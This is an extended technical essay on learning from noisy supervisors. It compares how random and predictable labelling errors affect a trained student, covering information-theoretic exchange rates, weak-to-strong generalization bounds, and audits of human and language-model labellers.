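Xu and colleagues derive λ from Shannon's channel coding theorem. The theorem doesn't establish λ, because it assumes a well-designed code and a receiver that can decode it, and labelling guarantees neither. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is computationally intractable in general, so a student may fail to find the true rule even when the labels contain enough information to identify it.

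Information theory sets a minimum number of labels. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely rules takes 10 bits, so a student needs at least 10 clean yes-or-no labels, or at least 36 from the clumsy grader. The ratio between these minimums is λ. But the customs official needed 55 reliable searches to find a rule that was right only 80% of the time, and the numbers of labels students actually need may not have the same ratio as the minimums.

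The minimum is often too low because a label can be informative about its own example but useless for choosing a rule. If two rules differ on only 5% of inputs, a clean label on any of the other 95% doesn't help separate them, though it still provides a full bit of information about its own answer. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) makes a related point about training data that includes worked reasoning as well as final answers. In its analysis, the number of examples needed depends on how well each example distinguishes the right rule from rules that give wrong answers.

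This approach gives a third estimate of how many clean labels one of the clumsy grader's labels is worth. A single clean label on an input where two rules differ decides between them. With noisy labels, the student chooses the wrong rule if wrong labels outnumber right ones on these disputed inputs. Once there are many disputed labels, each further one multiplies the chance of this mistake by about 2√(η(1 − η)), which is 0.8 at an error rate η of 20%. So a noisy label on a disputed input removes about a fifth of the remaining risk, where a clean one would remove all of it. If disputed inputs are rare, a noisy label is worth about 0.2 clean ones, compared with 0.278 and 0.36 by the other two measures.

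When the error rate η is close to 50%, all three rates are proportional to (1 − 2η)², but it is less certain how many clean labels the weak ones replace in practice. In Xu and colleagues' test on lymph-node images, 50,000 labels with 27.2% random errors, plus a few clean labels, did about as well as somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 clean labels, fewer than the roughly 7,800 that λ predicts.

### Too few labels

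Errors cancel only when the student can pool enough labels. Suppose it takes a majority vote among training examples that share the same true answer. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a vote of eleven only 1.2%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a vote of eleven is still wrong about 25% of the time, and the student needs roughly 125 labels to get down to 1.2%.

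One way to reduce label noise is to pay several people to label each example, then train the student on the majority label. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* compares this with buying one label each for many more examples, and finds that majority voting needs slightly more labels in total. A student that learns a general rule already pools labels across examples, so repeated labels save nothing when examples are cheap.

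Rolnick and colleagues measured how many labels a network needs as noise increases. They diluted a set of clean labels with labels drawn at random from all the classes. On MNIST, a network was still 91% accurate with 100 random labels for every clean one, when only about 11% of all labels were right, compared with 10% if every label had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, another network stayed above 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one.

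These striking 2017 results came from adding random labels to a fixed number of clean ones, which made the dataset many times larger. When the researchers varied the number of clean labels, they found that training failed below a critical amount. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones (about 22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when each came with 50 (about 510,000 in total).

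The conversion factor λ accounts for most of this difference. Measured by λ, a label in the first mixture is equivalent to 0.0133 clean labels and a label in the second to 0.0007, so the two datasets are equivalent to about 290 and 365 clean labels. These totals are within about 25% of each other, even though the information per label differs by a factor of nearly 19. The network needed somewhat more labels under the heavier noise than λ predicts.

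Rolnick and colleagues also studied how errors cancel during training. A network usually learns from a batch of examples at a time, averaging the adjustments computed from each label. Adjustments from random labels mostly cancel because they point in different directions, while those from the surplus of correct labels consistently move the network towards the right answers. Larger batches made networks more robust to noise, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as noise increased. For ordinary batches, they found that noisier labels required a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step.

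### Memorised errors

The argument for cancellation assumes that the student learns a rule that fits the labels on average, which a network that memorises individual labels does not do. An extreme case is a student that answers every new question by copying the label of the most similar training example. Even if similar examples always have the same true answer, this student is wrong 20% of the time when it learns from the clumsy grader. Its PGR is zero, although the grader's errors are completely random. More labels don't help, because the student never combines them.

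*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* reports that its networks generalised instead of merely memorising the noise. However, its usual procedure made memorisation difficult, because each image appeared once with its true label and many times with random ones, and no network can reproduce conflicting labels for the same image. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, with 2,500 clean labels, in which the noisy labels went to images that appeared nowhere else in the training set. The results were almost identical, so the repetition does not explain the networks' success at that scale. A larger network that trains for longer on one label per example could still behave differently.

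Stopping training early can keep the network from fitting individual errors. Xu and colleagues decided when to stop by monitoring performance on a separate set of clean labels. A student that trains for too long can learn much less from the same weak labels, and the exchange rate between noisy and clean labels doesn't account for this.

### Error rates near the threshold

Yes-or-no labels with random errors carry no information at an error rate of 50%. Just below that rate, learning is still possible in principle, but the number of labels needed rises very steeply. By the squared factor, matching one clean label takes 100 weak labels at an error rate of 45% and 2,500 at 49%. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* allows the student more examples and more computing time as the error rate approaches 50%.

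It is also hard to tell how close a supervisor is to the threshold. Suppose an audit of 200 labels finds that 45% are wrong. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 41.5% or 48.5%. By the squared factor, 10,000 labels are worth about 290 clean ones at the lower rate and 9 at the higher rate. Angluin and Laird first assume that the student knows an upper limit on the error rate, because the limit determines how many labels the student needs. They then show how to estimate the limit from the noisy labels.

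An average error rate below 50% doesn't guarantee that the student will learn the true rule either, because errors can be more common on some inputs than on others. The true rule remains the best fit as long as the rate stays below 50% on every input. Theorists call this condition Massart noise, and Diochnos includes it in his survey. If a supervisor's error rate averages 45%, even modest variation can break this condition. For example, if it is wrong on 35% of one kind of question and 55% of another equally common kind, a student given more labels will learn the right answers to the first kind and the wrong answers to the second.

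## Why predictable errors break the conversion

The conversion from weak labels to clean ones relies on errors cancelling when the student pools many labels. Predictable errors don't cancel, because similar examples get the same wrong label, so extra labels only make the student more confident in the supervisor's wrong answers.

### Where naive training ends up

Naive training usually minimises the log loss, which penalises the student for giving a low probability to the label it then sees. Suppose answers of a certain kind get the label "correct" with probability p, and the student predicts "correct" with probability q. Its average loss is

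−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. A student with enough capacity to choose q separately for every kind of input, and enough labels to estimate p, therefore ends up predicting how the supervisor labels each input.

For the clumsy grader, p is 0.8 on correct answers and 0.2 on wrong ones, so the more likely label is always right. For a supervisor that always gives the same input the same label, p is 1 or 0, and the student reproduces every label. If this supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, the student is wrong on the same 20%.

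A third hypothetical grader marks everything correctly except geometry, which makes up a fifth of the exam, and reverses every mark there. If half the geometry answers are correct, this grader fails 100 correct answers and passes 100 wrong ones out of 1,000. The clumsy grader has the same confusion matrix, so both provide 0.278 bits per label, and λ converts 10,000 labels from either grader to 2,780 clean ones. Yet the clumsy grader's student approaches 100% accuracy as labels accumulate, while the geometry grader's student never gets past 80%.

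No fixed ratio converts the geometry grader's labels into clean labels for the second student. If that student would need 100 clean labels to reach 80%, then both 10,000 and a million of the grader's labels are equivalent to about 100 clean ones.

Xu and colleagues derive the same limit in their model of weak supervision. When the student trains only on weak labels, its error approaches the labeller's own as the number of labels grows. This holds for any student architecture that can represent the labeller's rule, so extra capacity doesn't lower the limit.

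They also compared the two kinds of error directly, using the lymph-node images for cancer detection. The vision-language model mislabelled 27.2% of the images, so the researchers made a second set of labels by randomly flipping the same share of the true ones. Each student trained on 50,000 weak labels of one kind plus ten clean ones. Given one cancerous image and one healthy one, the student trained on the labels with random errors scored the cancerous image higher 94.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the student trained on the model's labels.

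Students trained only on clean labels scored 83.2% with 50 labels and 86.8% with 100. The model's 50,000 labels were therefore worth between 50 and 100 clean ones, compared with the 1,000 to 5,000 for the labels with random errors. Measuring the information in the labels would not have revealed this difference. On a balanced yes-or-no task, evenly split random errors leave the fewest bits possible at a given accuracy. The model's labels therefore carried at least as much information as the random ones, and converting that information with λ would have given 7,800 clean labels or more. A later section covers language-model experiments that show a similar difference between random and predictable errors.

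On skin lesions, labels with random errors did about 19 points better than the model's labels when clean labels were scarce. On chest X-rays, the model's labels did better by three to four points. Most of the conditions in that dataset are rare, and random flips remove most of the information from labels for rare conditions. If 2% of patients have a condition and 28.3% of the labels are flipped, about 28 patients in 100 get a false positive and fewer than two get a true one. Such labels carry only about 0.01 bits each. The X-ray comparison matched the two sets of labels on error rate but not on information, so it doesn't show that predictable errors are harmless.

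### Predictable noise costs a receiver less

In information theory, predictable noise does less damage than random noise, which seems to contradict these results. Write each true answer Y as 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 when the supervisor makes an error and 0 otherwise. The weak label is then

Ỹ = Y ⊕ Z

where ⊕ is addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so that an error flips the answer. Saberi, Farokhi and Nair (2020), in *An Explicit Formula for the Zero-Error Feedback Capacity*, cite a standard result for channels of this kind, whose noise may be correlated over time but does not depend on the message. For binary symbols the capacity is

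C = 1 − H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the entropy rate of the noise, the average uncertainty about whether the next symbol is flipped for someone who knows which earlier symbols were flipped. The formula holds whether or not the sender can see what the receiver gets.

Each of the following kinds of noise flips 20% of the symbols.

| Pattern of flips | Entropy rate of the noise | Capacity in bits per symbol |
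|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| In bursts: 80% likely after a flip, 5% otherwise | 0.374 | 0.626 |
| Every fifth symbol | 0 | 1 |

A receiver who knows that every fifth symbol is wrong can flip it back and lose nothing. Misra and Weissman (2012), in *The Porosity of Additive Noise Sequences*, point out that the same correction works for any fixed sequence of flips, however irregular, if the receiver has stored the whole sequence. For a more meaningful answer, they limited the sender and receiver to finite memory. The capacity is then one minus the noise sequence's compressibility, which is the smallest fraction of its length to which a finite-memory machine can reduce it. So the harm from a given set of errors depends on what the receiver can compute, much as the predictability of a supervisor's errors depends on the student.

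The geometry grader is like the last row of the table. A receiver who can see each answer's subject and knows about the reversal gets one full bit from every label. By the usual reasoning in information theory, this grader should be far more useful than the clumsy one.

The formula requires noise that doesn't depend on the message, and the grader who goes by length breaks this requirement. Among long answers, this grader is wrong exactly when the answer is wrong, so the labels add nothing for a receiver who can see the length. If two supervisors have predictable errors and identical confusion matrices, one can give a well-informed receiver one bit per label and the other zero, even though naive training produces an 80% accurate student from either.

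### Two worlds with identical labels

The receiver in these theorems has two pieces of information that the student lacks. The first is the code, the list of messages the sender might transmit, which lets the receiver notice when a garbled message isn't on the list. The second is the probability distribution of the noise. Partial knowledge of this distribution may be enough. Saberi and colleagues derive a capacity for error-free communication that depends only on which patterns of error are possible (for instance, never more than two errors in a row), not on how likely each one is. Their result applies when the sender can see what arrives and error-free communication is possible.

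If the true digits are independent fair coin tosses, they still look like fair coin tosses after someone flips every fifth digit. A receiver who knows neither the code nor the noise therefore cannot tell which digits are wrong, or even whether any are.

A student with only the exam answers and the geometry grader's labels is in a similar position. Call the original example world A, and let f be the rule that gives the true mark for every answer in it. We compare world A with another possibility, world B.

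| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True marks outside geometry | Follow f | Follow f |
| True marks in geometry | Follow f | Opposite of f |
| Supervisor | Reverses geometry | Never wrong |
| Weak labels outside geometry | Follow f | Follow f |
| Weak labels in geometry | Opposite of f | Opposite of f |

The student receives the same data in both worlds, so any training method that uses only these data produces the same student in both. If the method involves chance, it produces each possible student with the same probability in both. Any mark the student gives a geometry answer is right in one world and wrong in the other. The student's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 20%, so no method can achieve an error rate below 10% in both.

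Naive training gives a student that is 100% accurate in world B and 80% accurate in world A. A student that guessed at random in geometry would be 90% accurate in either world. More labels would not help, because the new labels would also be the same in both worlds.

World B seems absurd only to a reader who already knows some geometry. On a task where nobody can check the answers, it may be hard to tell which world is real.

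Random errors don't remove this ambiguity. The clumsy grader's labels would look the same if the true marks in geometry were the opposite of f and the grader were wrong on 80% of geometry answers and 20% of the rest. Naive training in effect treats the most common label for each kind of input as the true one. This is correct under the Massart condition from the previous section, which requires an error rate below 50% on every input. The weak labels alone can't show whether the condition holds. It holds for the clumsy grader, but the geometry grader's error rate is 100% on a fifth of the exam, so naive training leads the student to world B.

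### Correlated errors and joint information

Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which predictable errors reduce the information in the labels. Their vision-language model tends to make the same mistake on similar images. They write ρ for the correlation between errors on different examples and claim that it lowers the exchange rate to

λ = (1 − ρ) × I(Y;Ỹ) / H(Y)

The reasoning is that n labels with correlated errors carry less joint information about the n true answers than n labels with independent errors.

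Under the channel formula, correlation between errors increases the information in the labels. Two labels for different questions in a balanced yes-or-no task, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, carry 0.556 bits in total if their errors are independent of each other and of the true answers. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, both labels are right 72% of the time, both are wrong 12% of the time, and just one is wrong 16% of the time. The entropy of this pattern of errors is 1.291 bits, and subtracting it from two bits leaves 0.709. The factor (1 − ρ) would have halved the original 0.556 bits to 0.278.

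With a correlation of 1, the labels are either all right (with probability 80%) or all wrong. A set of 10,000 such labels carries 9,999.3 of a possible 10,000 bits, because the receiver only needs to find out whether to reverse the whole set, and the uncertainty about that is 0.722 bits. Yet Xu and colleagues' formula gives these labels a value of zero.

The proof goes wrong in one step, where it assumes that correlated errors add to the uncertainty left about the true answers after the receiver sees all the labels. That uncertainty can't exceed n × H(Y|Ỹ), the total left when the receiver judges each answer by its own label alone, because seeing the other labels too can't make the receiver less certain on average. If the true answers are independent of one another, as the proof also assumes, the joint information is therefore at least n × I(Y;Ỹ), however correlated the errors are.

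The factor might still be a useful rule of thumb for how much a naively trained student loses, but its value depends on how the analyst measures ρ, the correlation between errors. If two exam answers are drawn at random and the geometry grader got the first one wrong, the second still has a 20% chance of being about geometry, so the errors are uncorrelated. Measured this way, ρ is zero for both the geometry grader and the clumsy grader, and the formula gives them the same λ. Correlation appears only among answers that are similar in some way, and its size depends on which similarities the analyst chooses.

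A constant factor also can't produce a ceiling on accuracy. Even if ρ were 0.9, a million of the geometry grader's labels would be worth 27,800 clean ones, enough to take most students well above 80% accuracy. The rest of Xu and colleagues' model can produce a ceiling, because it includes a separate term for the labeller's bias, which more weak labels can't reduce. Their fitted exchange rates don't support the factor either. For two students on the skin-lesion images, the rates were 1.46 and 3.84, which would make a weak label worth more than a clean one, but (1 − ρ) can only lower λ.

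### Breaking the tie with clean labels

Since the weak labels are the same in worlds A and B, the student needs other evidence to choose between them. One clean label on a geometry answer is enough. If an auditor picks answers at random, ten clean labels will include no geometry answers about 11% of the time, and twenty will include none about 1% of the time.

Suppose the exam has five subjects, and the grader may have reversed all the marks in any of them. There are then 32 possible combinations of reversed subjects, and one clean label in each subject identifies the right one. The student can then reverse the marks where necessary, so five clean labels are enough to make all 10,000 weak labels correct. This is the advantage that the channel formula implied for predictable noise.

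Misra and Weissman describe communication schemes that reach capacity without anyone knowing the noise in advance, because the sender sees what arrives and compares it with what was sent to learn which symbols the channel flipped. An auditor with the answer key can learn about a supervisor's errors in the same way.

But the student must use the clean labels to work out where the supervisor goes wrong. If it trains naively on five clean labels mixed with 10,000 weak ones, the 2,000 weak labels on geometry will overwhelm the one clean label there. The method also depends on the errors following a simple rule. If the supervisor could be wrong on any subset of the answers, a clean label for one answer would give no information about the supervisor's errors on the others. And for the grader who goes by length, discovering the rule doesn't recover the true marks, because the labels show only whether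 each answer is long.

### Students that find the errors hard to fit

A student's prior knowledge can also break the tie by making some possible versions of the truth much less plausible than others, similar to how the receiver's code works. For example, a student that treats two answers with the same content alike can't learn that padding turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) built a theory on this idea. Their supervisor is a fixed rule that gives each input one label or none. They note that common models of label noise don't fit such a supervisor, because in those models a random process corrupts the labels. They instead analyze whether the student could copy the supervisor's errors without making others.

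Of the examples it labels from one true class, the supervisor gets a share α wrong, where α is below one half. The correctly labelled examples are good and the mislabelled ones are bad. Each example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and a student is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same answer.

The expansion condition requires good examples to have enough bad neighbours. Let U be any set of good examples on which a student of the given kind could be both right and robust, and which makes up more than some minimum share of the good examples. The condition is

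P(neighbours of U | bad) > c × P(U | good)

If U contains some share of the good examples, its neighbours must include more than c times that share of the bad ones. Suppose c is 0.8 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the good examples. The neighbours of those examples then include more than 72% of the bad ones. Neighbours within the class have the same true answer, and the student gives them the same answer, so it also gets these bad examples right despite their wrong labels.

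The condition only has to hold for sets that the student's type of model can produce, so different students may satisfy it to different degrees on the same data.

### From expansion to an error bound

For a yes-or-no task, the link between expansion and the student's accuracy takes only a few lines of algebra. Within one class, let d be the share of examples where the student disagrees with the weak label, and let r be the share of bad examples that it gets right. Every disagreement is either a new mistake on a good example or a correction of a bad one. The corrections amount to αr, so the new mistakes amount to d − αr. The student also repeats the supervisor's mistake on α(1 − r) of the examples. Its true error rate is therefore

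(d − αr) + α(1 − r) = d + α − 2αr

Without any corrections, this is d + α. If the student is right and robust on a share v of the good examples, expansion guarantees that r is greater than cv, which brings the error below d + α(1 − 2cv). Lang and colleagues assume that the student fits the weak labels well and is robust on most examples, in a way that ensures v is at least three quarters. Their bound is

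true error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] × (share of examples where the student is not robust)

Earlier theories of this type required the student to give most examples the same answer as all of their neighbours. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that requires agreement with only most of the neighbours, but in return it assumes a stricter form of expansion.

The theory gives an encouraging result for the grader who goes by length. Suppose that neighbours are longer and shorter versions of the same answer, that c is close to 1, and that the student is right and robust on all the good examples. If the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, the simpler formula gives an error of about 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 2) = 0, which means the student disagrees with the grader exactly where the grader is wrong.

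The geometry grader is a harder case for this theory. Rewording a geometry answer leaves its label wrong, so the bad examples have no good neighbours and c is zero. A student that ignores wording and length therefore gains nothing, although a few clean labels would solve the problem. The length grader is the opposite case, because clean labels can reveal the grader's reliance on length but can't recover the correct marks from its labels.

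### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues checked their bound on IMDb film reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. Only about 6% of reviews got a label.

The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. To find pairs of similar reviews where the rule labelled one correctly and the other incorrectly, the researchers had language models paraphrase reviews using the opposite keyword. For instance, the rule labels a negative review positive if it calls a film "an incredible burden", but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls it "a horrible burden". The researchers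 trained the student five times on different subsets of the data and used the lowest expansion and the highest error rates from these runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels that were wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

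The bounds in the table come from a slightly tighter formula than the one above. For negative reviews, the bound was well below the rule's error rate, which predicted that the student would correct many of the rule's mistakes, and it did. For positive reviews, the bound was above the rule's error rate, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. On average over the five runs, the student was about two points more accurate than the rule, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

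These figures support the theory but are not guarantees. Lang and colleagues left out the term for examples where the student isn't robust. They also couldn't search every possible student for the lowest expansion, which is computationally intractable, so the true c may be lower than the five runs suggest. With one dataset and two classes, the bound and the result could agree partly by luck.

The rule's labels hurt a simpler student much more. Its input was only which words a review contained. Trained on clean labels, it reached 84.9% accuracy, not far behind the SentenceBERT student's 89.4%, so it was capable of learning the task. But it could reproduce the rule's labels perfectly from two words. Trained on those labels, it had the same accuracy as the rule in both classes on the labelled reviews, and it classified every unlabelled review as negative. Its overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared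 with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student trained on the same labels.

Both students had the same weak labels, with the same confusion matrix and the same number of bits about the truth. They differed in how easily they could represent the supervisor's errors, so an exchange rate calculated from the labels alone can't work for predictable errors. A later section covers theories of linear students, which describe more exactly which errors a student inherits.

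A more capable student won't necessarily copy fewer of its supervisor's errors. Richer pretraining may lead it to treat texts with the same meaning alike, which makes a crude rule such as counting keywords harder to copy. But a student with enough capacity can still learn the rule as an exception to what it has already learned.

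## Testing whether a supervisor's errors are random or predictable

To find out whether a supervisor's errors will cancel out or whether a student will learn them, an auditor can have the supervisor label the same examples twice, train a model to predict the errors, or check whether a trained student repeats them. A confusion matrix can't show the difference. The three tests all need some clean labels, and each can give misleading results.

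### Labelling the same examples twice

Let e(x) be the chance that the supervisor mislabels input x. Its average over all inputs is the error rate η. Suppose the supervisor labels each input twice, and chance affects the two labels independently. Both are wrong with probability e(x)². On a yes-or-no task the two labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(x)(1 − e(x)). Averaged over all inputs, the disagreement rate is

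D = 2η − 2 × (average of e(x)²)

and rearranging gives

share of examples wrong both times = η − D/2

If the clumsy grader has an error rate of 0.20 and marks the exam again, D is 0.32 and the share it gets wrong both times is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is what chance would produce (0.2 × 0.2). Another supervisor with the same error rate but a D of only 0.10 gets 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 of the examples wrong both times. Three quarters of its errors recur, compared with a fifth of the clumsy grader's.

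Measuring D requires no clean labels, so an auditor can use thousands of examples for it and save the clean labels for estimating η. But D alone can't distinguish a perfect supervisor from the geometry grader, because it is zero for both.

D also limits how much a naively trained student's error rate can differ from its supervisor's. On any input, a single label differs from the supervisor's more common label with probability e(x) or 1 − e(x), whichever is smaller, and this is never more than 2e(x)(1 − e(x)). A student that learns the more common label for every input will therefore have an error rate within D of η, which is between 10% and 30% for the supervisor with a D of 0.10. The student ends up at 10% if the supervisor is always wrong on 10% of inputs and wrong slightly less than half the time on another 20%, and at 30% if "slightly less" becomes "slightly more". Distinguishing these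 cases takes many labels per input rather than two.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) applies the same identity to language models that score their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems. An error here means that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a correct one. If this happens with probability p for a given pair of solutions, the paper splits p into p², which it calls squared bias, and p(1 − p), the variance. The first is the chance of making the same mistake twice, and the second is half the disagreement rate. With R repeats (the paper uses 20), squaring the observed error frequency p̂ overestimates p² on average, so the paper subtracts p̂(1 − p̂)/(R − 1). For two repeats, this is the same as counting the pairs that the model got wrong both times.

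When the models averaged more scores per solution, the variance generally kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate this trend and estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

### Memory, temperature and the order of answers

The calculation assumes that the second label is a fresh attempt. If the clumsy grader remembers every mark and gives the same one again, D falls to zero and every error seems to recur, even though nothing in the answers predicts where the errors are.

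A delay makes raters less likely to repeat a label from memory, and so does changing how the example looks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), human raters judged some pairs of responses again after a long gap, with the two responses in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale.

For language models, the equivalent problem is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the output. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. An auditor can therefore change D considerably just by changing the temperature.

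A model that labels at temperature zero repeats nearly all its errors when it labels the same text again. But a repeated error can depend on a detail of wording that no student would learn, and it then behaves like a random error in training. Relabelling a reworded version of each example is therefore more informative than relabelling the original.

High repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but a strong bias toward one position. When Qwen judged pairs in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

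Whether a student can learn this habit depends on its input. If the labelling process shuffles the answers and the student scores each answer separately, its input doesn't show which one came first, so the position errors are random for that student. The repeats should therefore vary whatever varies by chance in the real labelling process, such as the order of the answers or the choice of worker, and keep everything else the same.

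Instructions usually stay the same for the whole dataset, so any errors they cause will recur. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeated samples under one prompt measure only the randomness in the model's output. The auditor has to vary the wording of the instructions to learn whether it affects the labels.

With more than two classes, two labels for the same example can differ and both be wrong, so η − D/2 no longer gives the share of examples labeled wrong both times. The auditor has to replace D with the share of examples where exactly one label is right, which requires clean labels for the repeated examples.

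### Predicting the errors from the student's features

To find out whether recurring errors follow a pattern the student could learn, an auditor can try to predict them. For each example in a sample with clean labels, let Z be 1 if the supervisor is wrong and 0 if it is right. The auditor trains a model to predict Z from the student's features (the numbers the student computes internally from each input), then tests the model on examples it has not seen.

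At an error rate of 20%, Z has an entropy of 0.722 bits. If the predictor's average log loss on new examples is 0.5 bits, the features explain 0.222 bits, or 31% of the entropy. For the geometry grader, a predictor that can recognise geometry explains all of the entropy.

The result depends on the type of predictor, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this dependence part of the definition. They start by choosing a class of models, V. Let H_V(Z|X) be the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Z) the lowest without X. The usable information is

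I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

If V, the set of allowed models, contains every possible model, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message shows how the two can differ, because it has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to a model that can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information but, by the data processing inequality, can't increase mutual information.

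In the audit, X is the student's features, and V might contain only linear classifiers on those features, or every model that fine-tuning the student could produce. A small V may miss errors that the student could learn with more training, while a large V may overfit the few errors in the sample. If 5% of the supervisor's labels are wrong, a sample of 500 examples with clean labels will include only about 25 errors.

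Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but it is too loose for an audit of ordinary size. With 1,000 examples and predicted probabilities no lower than 1%, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the model class is already about one bit at 90% confidence, more than the whole 0.722 bits. Testing the auditor's trained model on new examples is more practical. On average, this gives a lower bound on the usable information, because the best model in the class would do at least as well as the trained one. Their paper applies the measure to tasks such as inferring gene networks, not to supervisors' errors.

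A more serious problem is that predicting errors from features alone can miss the grader who goes by length. This grader is wrong on 20% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones. If the features reveal length but not whether an answer is correct, they give zero bits of information about the grader's errors, as with the clumsy grader. The student can still copy every mistake by labeling answers by length.

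The solution is to give the predictor the true label as well. It can then learn that the grader is wrong whenever a long answer is incorrect or a short one is correct, which explains all 0.722 bits. For the clumsy grader, the true label doesn't help. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a similar quantity, usable conditional information, which measures how much information one variable adds for a given class of models when another variable is already known.

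Knowing the true label can reduce the entropy of the error even without any features. For the lenient grader, who passes 40% of wrong answers at random and never fails a correct one, it reduces the entropy from 0.722 to 0.485 bits. The auditor should count only the further reduction from the features. Running the predictor without the true label is also useful, because it shows how well someone could find and correct errors in labels that nobody has checked.

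### Splitting agreement by correctness

A predictor shows only what the student could learn. The auditor can find out what it did learn by training it on the weak labels and measuring how often it agrees with the supervisor on new examples, separately for those the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong. If agreement is high on the first group and low on the second, the student learned the task without the errors.

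The student's overall rate of agreement with the supervisor can't show whether the supervisor's errors are random or predictable. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate on a yes-or-no task and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. If the student agrees with every correct label and no incorrect ones, it is 100% accurate. If it agrees with 80% of the correct labels and 80% of the incorrect ones, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

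The results for the hypothetical graders show how the tests can conflict. The table assumes that the student is trained naively on plenty of labels and that its features let it recognise correct answers, except in the last row, where they reveal only length.

| Grader | D | Bits of error explained by features alone | Bits explained by features beyond the true label | Agreement where the grader is wrong |
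|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Clumsy, but remembers earlier marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reverses geometry | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 100% |
| Goes by length | 0 | 0 | 0.722 | 100% |

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistakes without having learned them from the labels, because some questions are hard for everybody. Training a second student on clean labels helps measure how often this happens. If the first student repeats 40% of the supervisor's errors and the second repeats 30%, the weak labels account for only about ten percentage points. The test examples must also be new to the student, because a network that has memorised individual labels will reproduce random errors too. Burns and colleagues split agreement in this way for language models, and the next section covers their results.

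*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained on weak labels with students trained on clean ones. It tested 12 pairs of language models on 15 of the yes-or-no tasks from Burns and colleagues, using a training method that gives some weight to the student's own confident answers. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on clean labels was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28% or so, even though the model was capable of answering correctly.

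The weakly trained student was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the clean-label student got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Some of it could be luck, since two training runs of the same model often give different answers to borderline yes-or-no questions. A second run on clean labels would show how much of the 42.2% is luck.

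### Human labellers

People's errors are partly random and partly predictable. In *Who Said What*, eye specialists agreed with each other on 55.4% of grades, and repeated their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time when they saw the same photograph again. When two grades for a photograph differ, at least one is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. That minimum is 14.6% based on the repeated grades and 22.3% based on the disagreements between specialists.

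The gap between 55.4% and 70.7% suggests that specialists have stable habits of their own, which a student could learn if one specialist graded everything. Mistakes that all specialists share don't show up in either figure.

Preferences can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed two larger sets of human ratings and found that the typical rater was routinely inconsistent, not just a few careless ones.

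The most detailed evidence comes from human labels of photographs. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. Each of the three sets of labels had an error rate of 17% to 18%. A majority vote reduced this to 9.03%, and at least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of the images.

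These figures imply that 25% to 31% of one worker's errors fell on images that a given second worker also got wrong, compared with about 18% if their errors had been independent. Part of this overlap comes from some classes being harder than others, which a confusion matrix would show.

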